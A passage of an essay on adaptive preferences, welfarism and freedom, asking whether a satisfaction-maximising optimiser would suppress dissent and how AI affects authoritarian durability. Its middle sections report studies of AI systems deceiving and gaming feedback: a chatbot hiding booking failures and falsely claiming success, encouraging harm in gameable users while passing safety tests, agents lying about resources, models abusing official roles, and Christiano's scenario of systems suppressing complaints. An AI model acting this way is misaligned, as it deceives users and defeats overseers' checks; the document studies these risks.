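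Elster does not treat every adjustment this way. A Stoic who trains herself to want less has chosen her new wants, whereas the fox's change of mind happens without his noticing. Someone who prefers the village after living in both a village and a city has learned something about herself. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option returns. If the city began granting licences and the teacher wanted a newspaper again, her indifference was probably an adaptation to the ban. If she still did not want one, she may simply have changed her mind.

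The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen is less concerned with how such a preference arose than with the deprivation it can hide. He argues that people in lasting hardship, such as landless labourers and subjugated wives, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies because constant grief would be unbearable. Their happiness is real, but it is a poor measure of how badly off they are. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows reported being ill or in indifferent health, although widows in that society were not healthier than widowers. He also compares the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar. People in Kerala live much longer but report more illness, partly because education and clinics have taught them to recognise it. Longer lives also bring more illness, so adjusted expectations may not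 explain the whole difference.

Sen therefore proposes to judge people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. An assessor would ask whether the teacher could publish a newspaper if she chose to, and would not need to decide whether her contentment was genuine.

### The charge of paternalism

If officials discount the teacher's 70 because she has adapted, they claim to know her interests better than she does. The philosopher Uma Narayan warns against this in an essay on veiled women in a religious community in Delhi. Many of the women disliked some of the restrictions but valued the standing that the veil gave them in the community. Narayan argues that they were bargaining within limited options, and that an outsider who called their choices mere products of oppression would miss how much thought had gone into them.

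Disability is another reason for caution. Many disabled people rate their lives far higher than non-disabled people expect. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that if others dismiss this testimony as adaptation, disabled people can never give evidence that their lives go well, because any contentment they report will be taken as further evidence of adaptation.

Authoritarian governments can use the same reasoning against their critics. Soviet psychiatrists treated a dissident's discontent as a sign of illness, so nothing he said could count against the government. If officials are allowed to correct reports of contentment, they can also correct complaints by claiming that foreign propaganda has distorted what people want.

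The objection is strong against altering people's scores or forcing them to live differently, but weaker against restoring an option. If the city grants newspaper licences, nobody has to apply. The teacher can keep her score of 70 and her dislike of newspapers, and the city has not overruled her. Some paternalism remains, because somebody has to decide which missing options matter, and a city cannot investigate every option that residents have stopped seeking. Deciding this through public argument is safer than leaving it to officials, but soft control restricts the freedom to criticise that such argument requires.

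Low demand is not always a result of adaptation. The Beijing students who ignored foreign news until Chen and Yang encouraged them to read it may not have known what they were missing.

### What a score of satisfaction cannot contain

Suppose two cities have identical satisfaction scores, resident by resident. In one, 30,000 people score 30 because they have a painful, incurable disease, while in the other the same number score 30 because officials punish them for their opinions. Sen uses the term "welfarism" for the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on the utility, or well-being, of the people in it. A welfarist who accepts these scores as measures of well-being must judge the two cities equally good. Sen objects that welfarism ignores information about rights and liberties that ought to affect the judgement.

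In 1970, Sen proved that even a small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which most economists accept. This principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether to read a particular book. For some sets of preferences, any rule that respects both principles will produce a circular ranking, for example by placing A above B, B above C, and C above A.

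His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two men, a prude and a libertine:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
| Libertine | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer the book himself than let it corrupt the libertine, while the libertine thinks it would do the prude good. The circle takes three steps:

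1. Whether the prude reads the book is his own business, and he would rather not. So nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
2. Whether the libertine reads it is his own business, and he would like to. So the libertine reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it. By the Pareto principle, that is better too.

Whichever outcome society picks, one of the principles condemns it in favour of another.

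One response is that the men could agree that the prude will read the book and the libertine won't, since both prefer that to each deciding for himself. But enforcing the deal would require someone to check what the prude reads in private, which would intrude on his liberty. The philosopher Robert Nozick concluded instead that rights should not be part of the ranking. They first settle certain matters, such as who decides what the prude reads, and society then ranks only the possibilities that remain.

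The circle arises because each man has strong preferences about what the other reads, so the theorem does not show that liberty and welfare usually conflict. But a government that maximises the satisfaction of all preferences has to count such preferences too. If most residents dislike a minority's newspaper, closing it may raise total satisfaction, even though those residents never have to read it.

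### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. On his account, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, without having to answer to her interests, even if he never does. His central example is a slave whose kindly master lets her do as she likes, but only while his good mood lasts. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything but has the legal power to refuse her.

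Pettit's argument for this definition begins with adaptive preferences. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, pointed out that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell. If he did, people could gain freedom just by adapting to captivity. Pettit adds that a slave also does not become free by charming her master into letting her leave, because she, like the prisoner, still has no control over whether she can leave.

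Defenders of the older idea of freedom as non-interference, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that they can explain what is wrong with the kindly master. The slave can walk to town, but she cannot be sure of doing so if she annoys him. This restricts what she can do, to a degree that depends on how likely he is to interfere. Their account also avoids a difficulty for Pettit's, on which domination can seem to be everywhere because almost any large group could overpower one person if it chose to. But if the likelihood of interference were zero, Carter and Kramer would find little loss of freedom, while Pettit would still consider the slave dominated.

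### The welfarist's reply

A welfarist can grant that the slave is unfree and ask why that matters if her life goes well. If she worries about the master's moods, flatters him or gives up plans that might displease him, her well-being suffers and a good measure should show it. If he may turn cruel next year, her expected future well-being is lower too. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, defended liberty largely on the grounds that people usually know their own lives best and that open argument corrects mistakes. On this view, a score that stays high when freedom disappears is a bad measure of welfare and should be improved.

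There is evidence that freedom affects reported well-being. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found in 2008 that average happiness had tended to rise in countries where people felt they had gained more freedom of choice. Sen argues that a free press and elections help prevent famines because they put governments under pressure to respond to starvation. This is a large benefit to welfare, but an annual satisfaction survey would not detect it until a harvest failed.

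The famine argument supports a broad idea of welfare better than it supports the official figures. A welfarist who counts the risk of future disasters needs information about courts, elections and newspapers, because data on current satisfaction do not include it. In practice, she and Pettit would both want to know whether the mayor can cancel a licence without giving a reason. They would still disagree about a resident who lives under an unaccountable mayor but never worries about it or suffers from it. No survey can settle that disagreement, because it is about what is valuable rather than what happened to the resident.

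### Three residents with the same score

Suppose a printer, the teacher and a café owner each rate their lives at 70. The printer feels closer to 30 but is afraid to say so. He would change his answer if the city guaranteed anonymity and he believed the guarantee. A list experiment could also help estimate how common this fear is, if enough people share it.

Anonymity would not change the teacher's answer, because she already says what she thinks. The city would have to offer newspaper licences and see whether she and others like her applied. The reform might revive her old ambition and make her less satisfied, especially if she started a newspaper and it struggled. An official whose promotion depended on mean satisfaction would therefore have a reason to keep the ban.

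The café owner likes her life, and her score of 70 is accurate because she is neither frightened nor resigned. The mayor happens to like her coffee, but he can close her café whenever he wishes. To protect her, the city would have to change the licensing law so that he needed a reason to close the café and she could challenge the closure in an independent court. Her score might stay at 70 after that change.

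## Whether an optimising system would suppress dissent without being told to

An official whose promotion depended on mean satisfaction might still lift the invented city's ban on newspapers, out of sympathy for the teacher or fear of a scandal. Suppose the city replaces him with an optimiser that can grant permits, run the survey and pay people to move. It chooses whatever raises mean satisfaction most for the money spent, and its instructions do not mention the dissenting group.

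### The cheapest route

A score can rise because people's conditions improve, because they give different answers, because their complaints are relabelled, or because the population being measured changes. An optimiser ranks these changes by how much they raise the score and how many resources they take, so it picks whichever raises the score with the fewest resources unless something forbids it.

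In the city, raising the dissenting group's satisfaction by 20 points adds 0.6 to the mean, while the group's departure adds 1.2. Departure therefore gives more points for the money unless it costs more than twice as much as the improvement. The costs in this table are invented:

| Action | Added to the mean | Cost | Points per million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build better housing for the group, worth 20 points to each member | 0.6 | 60 million | 0.01 |
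| Pay the whole group to leave | 1.2 | 30 million | 0.04 |
| Stop delaying the group's permits, also worth 20 points to each member | 0.6 | 1 million | 0.6 |
| Stop sending the group survey reminders, so that most members no longer reply | 1.0 | 0.1 million | 10 |

On these figures, the optimiser would start by dropping the survey reminders. It would then gain less from ending the permit delays, because once most of the group has stopped replying, its members supply only about 0.5% of the answers. Making each of them 20 points more satisfied would add 0.1 to the observed mean instead of 0.6.

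The order depends on the costs. If the law required the city to send reminders to everyone, ending the delays would come first and the group would be better off. Suppression therefore need not be the cheapest option, but when it is, the score gives the system no reason to avoid it.

A system may also have an incentive to do something and not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve a system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually does it. For example, a recommender system might perform better if certain users left, but never drive them away because it cannot predict which recommendations would do so or because other incentives outweigh this one. The city's arithmetic shows that an incentive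 to suppress dissent can be present, but experiments are needed to establish whether systems pursue such incentives.

### Christiano's scenario

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to society in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, under the heading "You get what you measure". He argued that machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, but helps less with other goals. Society would therefore get better at raising reported life satisfaction than at helping people live well, and better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

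Policing is one of his examples. At first, police use the new tools to lower complaints and make people feel safer, much as everyone hoped. Eventually the figures keep improving because the system hides its failures, suppresses complaints and manipulates citizens. People notice some of these problems and correct the measures. But as the systems grow more complex, the corrections also come to depend on trial and error against something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

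The scenario could arise from companies, police forces and legislators each pursuing their own measure. It needs no single powerful optimiser and, unlike informational autocracy, no ruler with something to hide. The main dispute is whether people can keep correcting the measures as fast as the systems learn to exploit them. Christiano forecast an answer with little evidence, and the experiments below test only smaller parts of the question.

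### When badly served users leave

A group can disappear from a system's data without anyone removing it. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled a company that trains a product, such as a speech recogniser, to make as few errors as possible on average. Users it serves badly are more likely to quit, and the company retrains it on data from those who remain and some newcomers. As a group shrinks, the errors its members experience count for less in the average, so the next version may serve them even worse.

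In one of their examples, a system must choose a single number for two groups of users. One group's ideal number is −1 and the other's is 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from her ideal. If the groups are equal in size, the number with the lowest average loss is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the first group instead makes up 60% of users, the number with the lowest average loss is −0.2, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.64 and raises the smaller group's to 1.44.

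If the share of users who stay is *e*^(−loss), about 53% of the larger group and 24% of the smaller group stay. Hashimoto and colleagues show that under this rule the fair choice of 0 is unstable, so any small imbalance eventually grows, even if equal numbers of newcomers join both groups.

They found the same pattern in a simulation that began with two groups of equal size and similarly high accuracy for both. One group gained slightly more users by chance, and retraining then favoured that group. In most runs, accuracy for the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

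Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the system for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the mix it observes. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess of larger ones, so a few badly served users can outweigh many well served ones. The designer has to estimate how small the smallest group might be, but not who belongs to it. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%, and at about 75% for a group that made up only 1% of users.

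Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers who used autocomplete to retype tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Scores for the Standard American English tweets fell slightly. The researchers then simulated what would happen over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

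This work shows that a system can drive people out without anyone intending it. The training never selected for making people leave as a way to improve the average, and those who left were dissatisfied customers rather than political opponents. It is also far easier to stop using an autocomplete system than to leave a city.

The remedy is limited too, because it relies on losses that appear in the data. If the frightened printer reports a satisfaction of 70, robust training will ignore him as already well served. People could also fake large losses to gain influence, and Hashimoto and colleagues say it is hard to tell such an attack from a real minority. They consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or criminal justice.

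### When a system changes what people want

A recommender system can also raise its score by changing its users. Researchers call it auto-induced distributional shift when a system's own outputs change the people or data it encounters. In 2022, Micah Carroll and other researchers studied a version in which a recommender system gains by shifting users' preferences towards things that are easier to supply.

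Suppose the invented city's news app earns a point whenever a resident likes an article. The teacher wants investigations of the mayor, which are scarce. The app could find more of them, or it could show her gardening articles until she prefers those. After a year of gardening articles, she likes more of what she sees, and the app's score has risen. Her new taste is an adaptive preference, and the app may have produced it without its designer ever thinking about politics.

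Carroll and his colleagues found, using simulated users, that a penalty for straying too far from preference changes considered safe could prevent manipulation while keeping users engaged. Somebody still has to decide which changes are safe, which is the same problem as deciding whether the teacher's contentment is genuine.

How far ahead a system optimises also matters. A system that selects each article only for the next click gains nothing from a change in taste that takes a year. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes how such short-sighted training can hide an incentive from a learner. In the city, this training would protect residents better against slow changes to their preferences than against being expelled or silenced, which raises the next survey result.

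### When a system treats a few people differently

Language models made it possible to test whether a system would single people out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on these ratings.

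In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Background descriptions implied that the gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. It still learned to do so when the descriptions did not say that the gameable users were gullible.

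Standard tests did not reveal the change. When 2% of users were gameable (20,000 people in a city of a million), the trained model's scores for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

A second setting is closer to a complaints office. Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to get better ratings by hiding the failure, although its designers had not asked it to. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, changed the subject, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

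The researchers tried two main safeguards. First, they mixed in safety training, which changed the harmful behaviour little even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

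When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An investigator of soft control who searched such records for a plan to hurt anyone would seldom find one. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so these records cannot establish its motives.

The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can lead a system to harm a small group that the designer never named, but it is weaker evidence about dissent. The chatbot harmed people when doing so won their approval, whereas dissenters lower a score by refusing to approve. It could not make an unhappy user leave or cancel her rating, so it had to earn her approval. When users asked about politics, it learned to flatter dissenters rather than suppress them, agreeing with users however extreme their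 views were.

Some evidence also involves real people. Williams and colleagues cite a separate 2024 study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The incident shows that the problem can reach a real product while average results look good, and that a company can notice and reverse it when millions of users are free to complain.

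### An allocator that kept people in

An optimiser with some control over people's income does not necessarily drive them out. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested one in an online game with people playing for real money. Four players depend on a common pool of 200 units. Each round, an allocator gives them money from the pool, and each player decides how much to return. The returned money grows by 40%. If a player receives 50 and returns 40, she keeps 10, and the pool gets back 56. If too many players keep everything, the pool empties and the game ends.

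The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used these imitations to train an allocator to maximise the total that all players took home. In the main comparison, 40 groups of new human players used each of four allocators for up to 40 rounds:

| Allocator | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted 40 rounds with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
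| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Shares proportional to each player's last return | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | 65% | about 36% |

The trained allocator often stopped funding players who returned little, but only briefly, and how generously it funded players depended on how much was in the pool. The proportional rule, which people had designed, was harsher because a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, had nothing to return, and so was permanently excluded. Players earned about 150% more under the trained allocator than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal, although the researchers had not trained the allocator for equality.

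This counts against the claim that an optimiser will generally shrink the population, but the result depends on the score. Koster and colleagues rewarded a total over all four players, so someone who was shut out added nothing, and the allocator could gain by letting her back in. If the score had been the average for players still in the game, the allocator might have gained less from readmitting people. The result also depends on the players' ability to replenish the pool. A similar allocator might give less protection to a resident who is too ill to work.

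Players in the game lost funding for keeping money. They could not criticise the allocator or organise against it, so the game does not test how an optimiser treats political opponents. But the allocator responded to what players returned and had no access to their reasons. It could not have distinguished a player who withheld money to protest against its decisions from a selfish one, and would probably have cut off the protester too.

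### A fishery that could expel its members

Language-model agents, which take actions as well as produce text, have also had the power to remove one another. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five of them in charge of a simulated fishery for 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. The agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law that passed could limit catches, move savings between members or expel a member.

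In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell until it could supply only 28 units a round. Five agents needed 35, so without savings the lake could feed only four.

Rehm's main score is "intact-community survival". A run succeeds if it lasts all 12 rounds and no agent becomes too poor to continue. Expulsion does not count as poverty, so a community can expel members and still score as intact. Rehm explains that the score measures survival without uncontrolled starvation, not whether every member remains, and he tracks expulsions separately.

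| Version of the harshest fishery | "Intact" runs out of 40 | How they succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 1 | It expelled four of its five members |
| Agents that reason at length before acting | 11 | All 11 reduced the membership |
| A shared treasury of 100 units at the start | 11 | Ten kept all five members, and one removed some |

The last two versions both had a success rate of 27.5%, but one relied on expulsion and the other mostly on sharing. This is the clearest experimental example of an aggregate score hiding expulsion. The treasury also shows that a community can choose an alternative only if it can afford it.

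However, the agents often proposed expulsions but usually voted them down. Under ordinary voting, across all three levels of scarcity, laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. In the harshest version, this reluctance to expel agents often led to collapse.

How a proposal was presented strongly affected how the agents voted. Rehm asked agents from eight models to vote on variations of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the expulsion would take effect later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not misunderstood the law. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the agents approved a delayed expulsion about as readily as a matching law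 that harmed nobody.

Governments also write rules that do not name anyone. A city might cancel the registration of any resident who goes two years without steady work. An agent that would reject an order to expel the teacher might approve that rule, which could later apply mainly to people who lost their jobs for criticising the mayor.

Telling voters that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the agent would not survive reduced it by only 10.

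The agents voted for or against expulsion because of scarcity, and none faced removal for its opinions. They also were not trained to raise Rehm's score. The experiment therefore shows that language-model agents can come up with removal and sometimes choose it without instructions. It does not show that a system trained to raise the score would do the same.

### Rule-breaking in simulated governments

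In other simulations, reported in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under three systems labelled communist, socialist and federal. These systems are simplified templates, not real countries, and differ in how they concentrate power and organise oversight. A separate language model then searched the transcripts for abuses, and its judgements agreed substantially with human judgements on a sample of 200 segments.

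GPT-5-mini had at least one governance failure in 87.5% of runs under the communist template, 30% under the socialist one and 75% under the federal one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shares were 40%, 10% and 80%. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed in every run under every template. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that, except for models that nearly always fail, the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does.

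GPT-5-mini and Claude both failed least under the socialist template, but they failed most under different ones, so the evidence for a general ranking of institutions is weak. The results better support the narrower claim that models can abuse official roles without being told to, and that the rules around them affect how often this happens. The study measured corruption and did not test whether the models would silence critics, though an official who takes a bribe may have a reason to silence whoever reports it.

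*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated societies for longer. Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days, with the same rules and starting conditions. The agents could trade, write, vote, steal and attack one another, and they could die by running out of energy or by a vote. In each of four worlds, a single model controlled all ten agents, while the fifth used a mixture of models.

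The world run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked best by ordinary standards. All ten agents survived, and they committed no thefts, assaults or arson. They also cast 98% of their votes for proposals, which Akkil and colleagues classify as rubber-stamping. This world also had the most verified cases of deception, at 18. In most of them, an agent told others it had run out of credits and needed help when the platform's records showed it still had some. A crime count would have missed both the deception and the voting pattern, and near-unanimous votes cannot show whether agents agreed or merely went along with one another.

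The inequality measure also covered only surviving agents. Two worlds had none by the end, so they received no score. In the mixed world, seven of the ten agents died, and the measure compared only the remaining three. The researchers state this limitation, but a reader who looked only at the inequality scores would not learn that any agents had died.

In the simulation, the researchers also used a language model to flag deception, then checked its flags against the platform's records. Of the 28 flags it raised in the mixed world, they verified 12, found seven to be wrong and could not check the other nine. Some of the wrong flags, there and in other worlds, were raised against agents who had reported real thefts or fires. An automated manager that punished every flagged agent would have punished some for truthfully reporting a crime, even without a rule against criticism, because its classifier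 labelled alarming accusations as lies.

Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per world and say that repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes but different figures. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best, so the results are a poor guide to how the models rank. Nobody had rewarded the agents for improving the world's scores, so the deception is not an example of an optimiser gaming a welfare metric.

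### How far the experiments apply to government

None of these experiments tests the whole argument. A direct test would give one system control over a simulated city's permits, surveys and population register, reward it for mean satisfaction, and include residents who oppose the authorities. Researchers could then make it easier or harder to expel or silence those residents and see what the system did. Even that would leave out much of what restrains a real government, because real citizens can recognise a pattern, tell journalists, strike or sue, while simulated residents do only what their designers allow.

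A second objection is that no known system has such authority. In Henan, people decided which bank depositors would receive red health codes, and the app carried out their decision. Vedanta and Kumaraguru write that governments have so far used AI agents only for narrow tasks in areas such as procurement and compliance, though they note that Albania appointed an AI "minister" in 2025 to fight corruption.

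But software can take part in optimisation without formal authority. Officials who try various measures and keep those that improve their figures are already optimising. The Chinese county leaders who had petitioners intercepted found an easy way to keep the petition count low, and they did it without AI. Their case is stronger evidence about government than any of the simulations, although those officials knew what they were hiding. If software recommended shorter survey hours in certain districts because this had raised satisfaction before, an official might approve the change without realising that satisfaction had risen because the shorter hours excluded the dissenting group.

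Companies also train modern models on much more than a single score. They teach them to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and respect people's rights, which may be why most of Rehm's agents voted against expelling a named member. Such training makes a crude plan to expel critics less likely, even if that would be the easiest route.

A second goal is less reliable against quieter measures, because it protects dissenters only if suppressing them scores badly on that goal. An instruction to obey the law would not stop the city's optimiser from dropping survey reminders if no law required them, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might not classify a shorter mailing list as harmful. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on user ratings, even though their model had already received safety training.

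## How long automated control could last

The dissenting group in the invented city stays silenced only while the city's government is in power, whether officials or an optimiser did the silencing. Authoritarian governments usually end in one of six ways: the elite splits, the security forces change sides, mass protest brings the government down, a leader dies without a secure successor, the economy fails, or foreign powers intervene.

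Suppose each of these six causes has a 1% chance of ending a government in any given year. The total risk would be about 6% a year, and governments would last about 17 years on average. If software removed the risks from protest and from the security forces, the total would fall to 4% and the average would rise to 25 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a government would have to keep the total below 0.07% a year. In reality, the causes affect one another. For example, a large protest may split the army. Even so, a technology that works against only some of the causes can lengthen authoritarian rule without making it close to permanent.

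### What software changes about each ending

Malaysia's ruling coalition lost the 2018 election after more than 60 years in power, partly because a former prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had joined the opposition. Software can help a leader notice such a split early, for example by recording which ministers meet. It can also replace some of the officials he has to trust. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that AI systems do not build power bases or refuse orders out of conviction, as long as somebody controls them successfully. But somebody has to run the surveillance, and a security chief with files on every minister is a dangerous rival to the leader.

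Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which security forces restrain a government. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits them from, and officers can refuse orders. Machines that patrolled streets and used force would weaken both restraints. Software that only identifies people leaves both in place, because officers still have to make the arrests.

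Software may be better at preventing mass protest than at preventing other threats to a government. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theory model by Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu, in which governments foresee that new technology will help people organise, so they act earlier to stop them. Dragu and Lupu predict that authoritarian governments will do this more often, and more effectively, as the technology advances. Stopping a protest doesn't resolve the grievance that caused it, so people may try again when the government is weaker.

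Succession is harder to automate. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people live more normally and began moving China towards a market economy. A surveillance system can help an ageing leader watch possible successors, but it cannot make them share his goals. Whoever succeeds him also gets the system and can use it differently.

President Suharto of Indonesia resigned in 1998 after a financial crisis led to mass protests and many of his ministers deserted him. People notice shortages even when censors hide the causes. If AI systems produced much of a country's output, its government could become less vulnerable, because it could tax that output and would lose less when citizens went on strike.

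Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, and better surveillance at home would have done little to stop them. A regime can more easily ignore legal pressure from abroad. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 he won a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights against mass facial recognition without strict safeguards, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

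Automation can also make a government dependent on foreign suppliers. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex's 2026 interview with Pan and Roberts, Pan pointed out that governments that run their surveillance on Chinese or American models would lose it if the supplier cut them off. Anthropic has already disrupted operations that relied on Claude. The risk of being cut off is smaller with open-weight models, which governments can download and run on their own computers.

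### Cameras and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that AI strengthens authoritarian rule. It combines records of unrest in China with government contracts and data on AI companies. According to *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), the study covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition services and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an incident.

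It is harder to show that these purchases reduced later protest, because unrest often fades by itself after a peak. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but which officials can't control. Suppose favourable weather raises the number of incidents from 10 to 14 in a prefecture with few cameras, but only from 10 to 11 in one with many. The cameras might account for the difference. The researchers found that favourable weather did raise unrest less in prefectures that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, even after allowing for differences in wealth.

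This is better evidence than a simple correlation between cameras and calm, but it is not an experiment, because officials chose where to buy cameras even though they had no control over the weather. A prefecture that bought cameras after a riot may also have hired more police, paid off the protesters or put pressure on local journalists. Because the records of unrest came from news reports, pressure on journalists could lower the count without preventing any protests. According to the paper's abstract, the purchases suppressed later unrest, but Dizikes quotes the researchers as acknowledging that they "cannot directly estimate the effect".

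They also examined the companies that sold the technology. Companies that won facial-recognition contracts produced about 49% more software products in the next two years than they had before, though some of that increase might have come anyway in a fast-growing industry. According to the abstract, AI companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm, so the contracts did not seem to help some firms at the expense of others. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation may sustain each other, contrary to the common argument that authoritarian governments eventually fall behind because they stifle innovation. If so, economic failure, one of the six causes, would be a weaker one, at least in this industry.

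Even a clear effect on protest would not show that the government will last longer. The Communist Party governed every prefecture throughout the study, so the data include no case in which the government fell.

The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright combined data on political institutions in 202 countries with records of mass protest. According to Democracy Digest, they found that autocracies that used digital repression faced a lower risk of protest than other autocracies.

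This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could explain it. A government with plenty of money and capable officials can afford better software and provide better services, which give people less reason to protest. A simple comparison could also understate how well the technology works. If governments buy surveillance because they face unrest, as Beraja and colleagues found in China, the heaviest users will include the governments in the most trouble. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), a working paper by the same three political scientists, also notes that every dictatorship uses repression to some degree. A researcher would therefore have to separate the effect of internet filters from that of the prisons that often accompany them.

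Fewer protests do not necessarily make a government last longer. A palace coup or a foreign army can remove a leader who has faced no protests.

### What rulers fail to see

A government that relies on surveillance needs it to warn of trouble. Local officials weaken that warning when they hide incidents from their superiors, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that they also exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Software can make this worse, because a risk score looks just as precise when it is calculated from inaccurate reports.

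Censorship also makes models that detect sensitive posts least reliable during a crisis, when the government most needs them. Roberts explained this to Truex, citing work by Eddie Yang of Purdue University. Suppose censors delete posts about failing banks for several years, and people stop writing them. A model trained to recognise sensitive posts from those that remain will have very few examples about banks. When a large bank collapses and thousands of people write about it at once, the model cannot identify the dangerous posts.

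Roberts also said AI could improve the government's information, because a machine can process data for the leadership without passing it through officials who have their own interests. The benefit probably depends on who collects the data. A district chief will struggle to hide a crowd that the capital's own cameras record, but a better model would not help where the district supplies the figures itself, such as a count of petitions. Pan was unsure whether governments would gain overall, since language models also produce vast amounts of new text that somebody has to sort.

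### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

In October 2022, after nearly three years of strict pandemic controls in China, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The next month, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and some made political demands. These became known as the White Paper protests because many people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for officials to punish. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

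Surveillance failed to prevent the White Paper protests. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a system tuned to identify individuals struggled with a large crowd united by shared frustration. But the protests did not threaten the Party's hold on power. The authorities gave up the zero-COVID policy, which was already straining the economy and the administration, then detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. It is impossible to say how much the protests contributed to the policy change.

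Pan told Truex that the backlash arose because the lockdowns had damaged daily life for a large share of the population. She was not sure that a similar backlash would follow if surveillance reduced street crime for most people and harmed only a small proportion. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might provoke less anger and so become stronger. The dissenting group in the invented city makes up 3% of residents, so its treatment might never lead to large protests.

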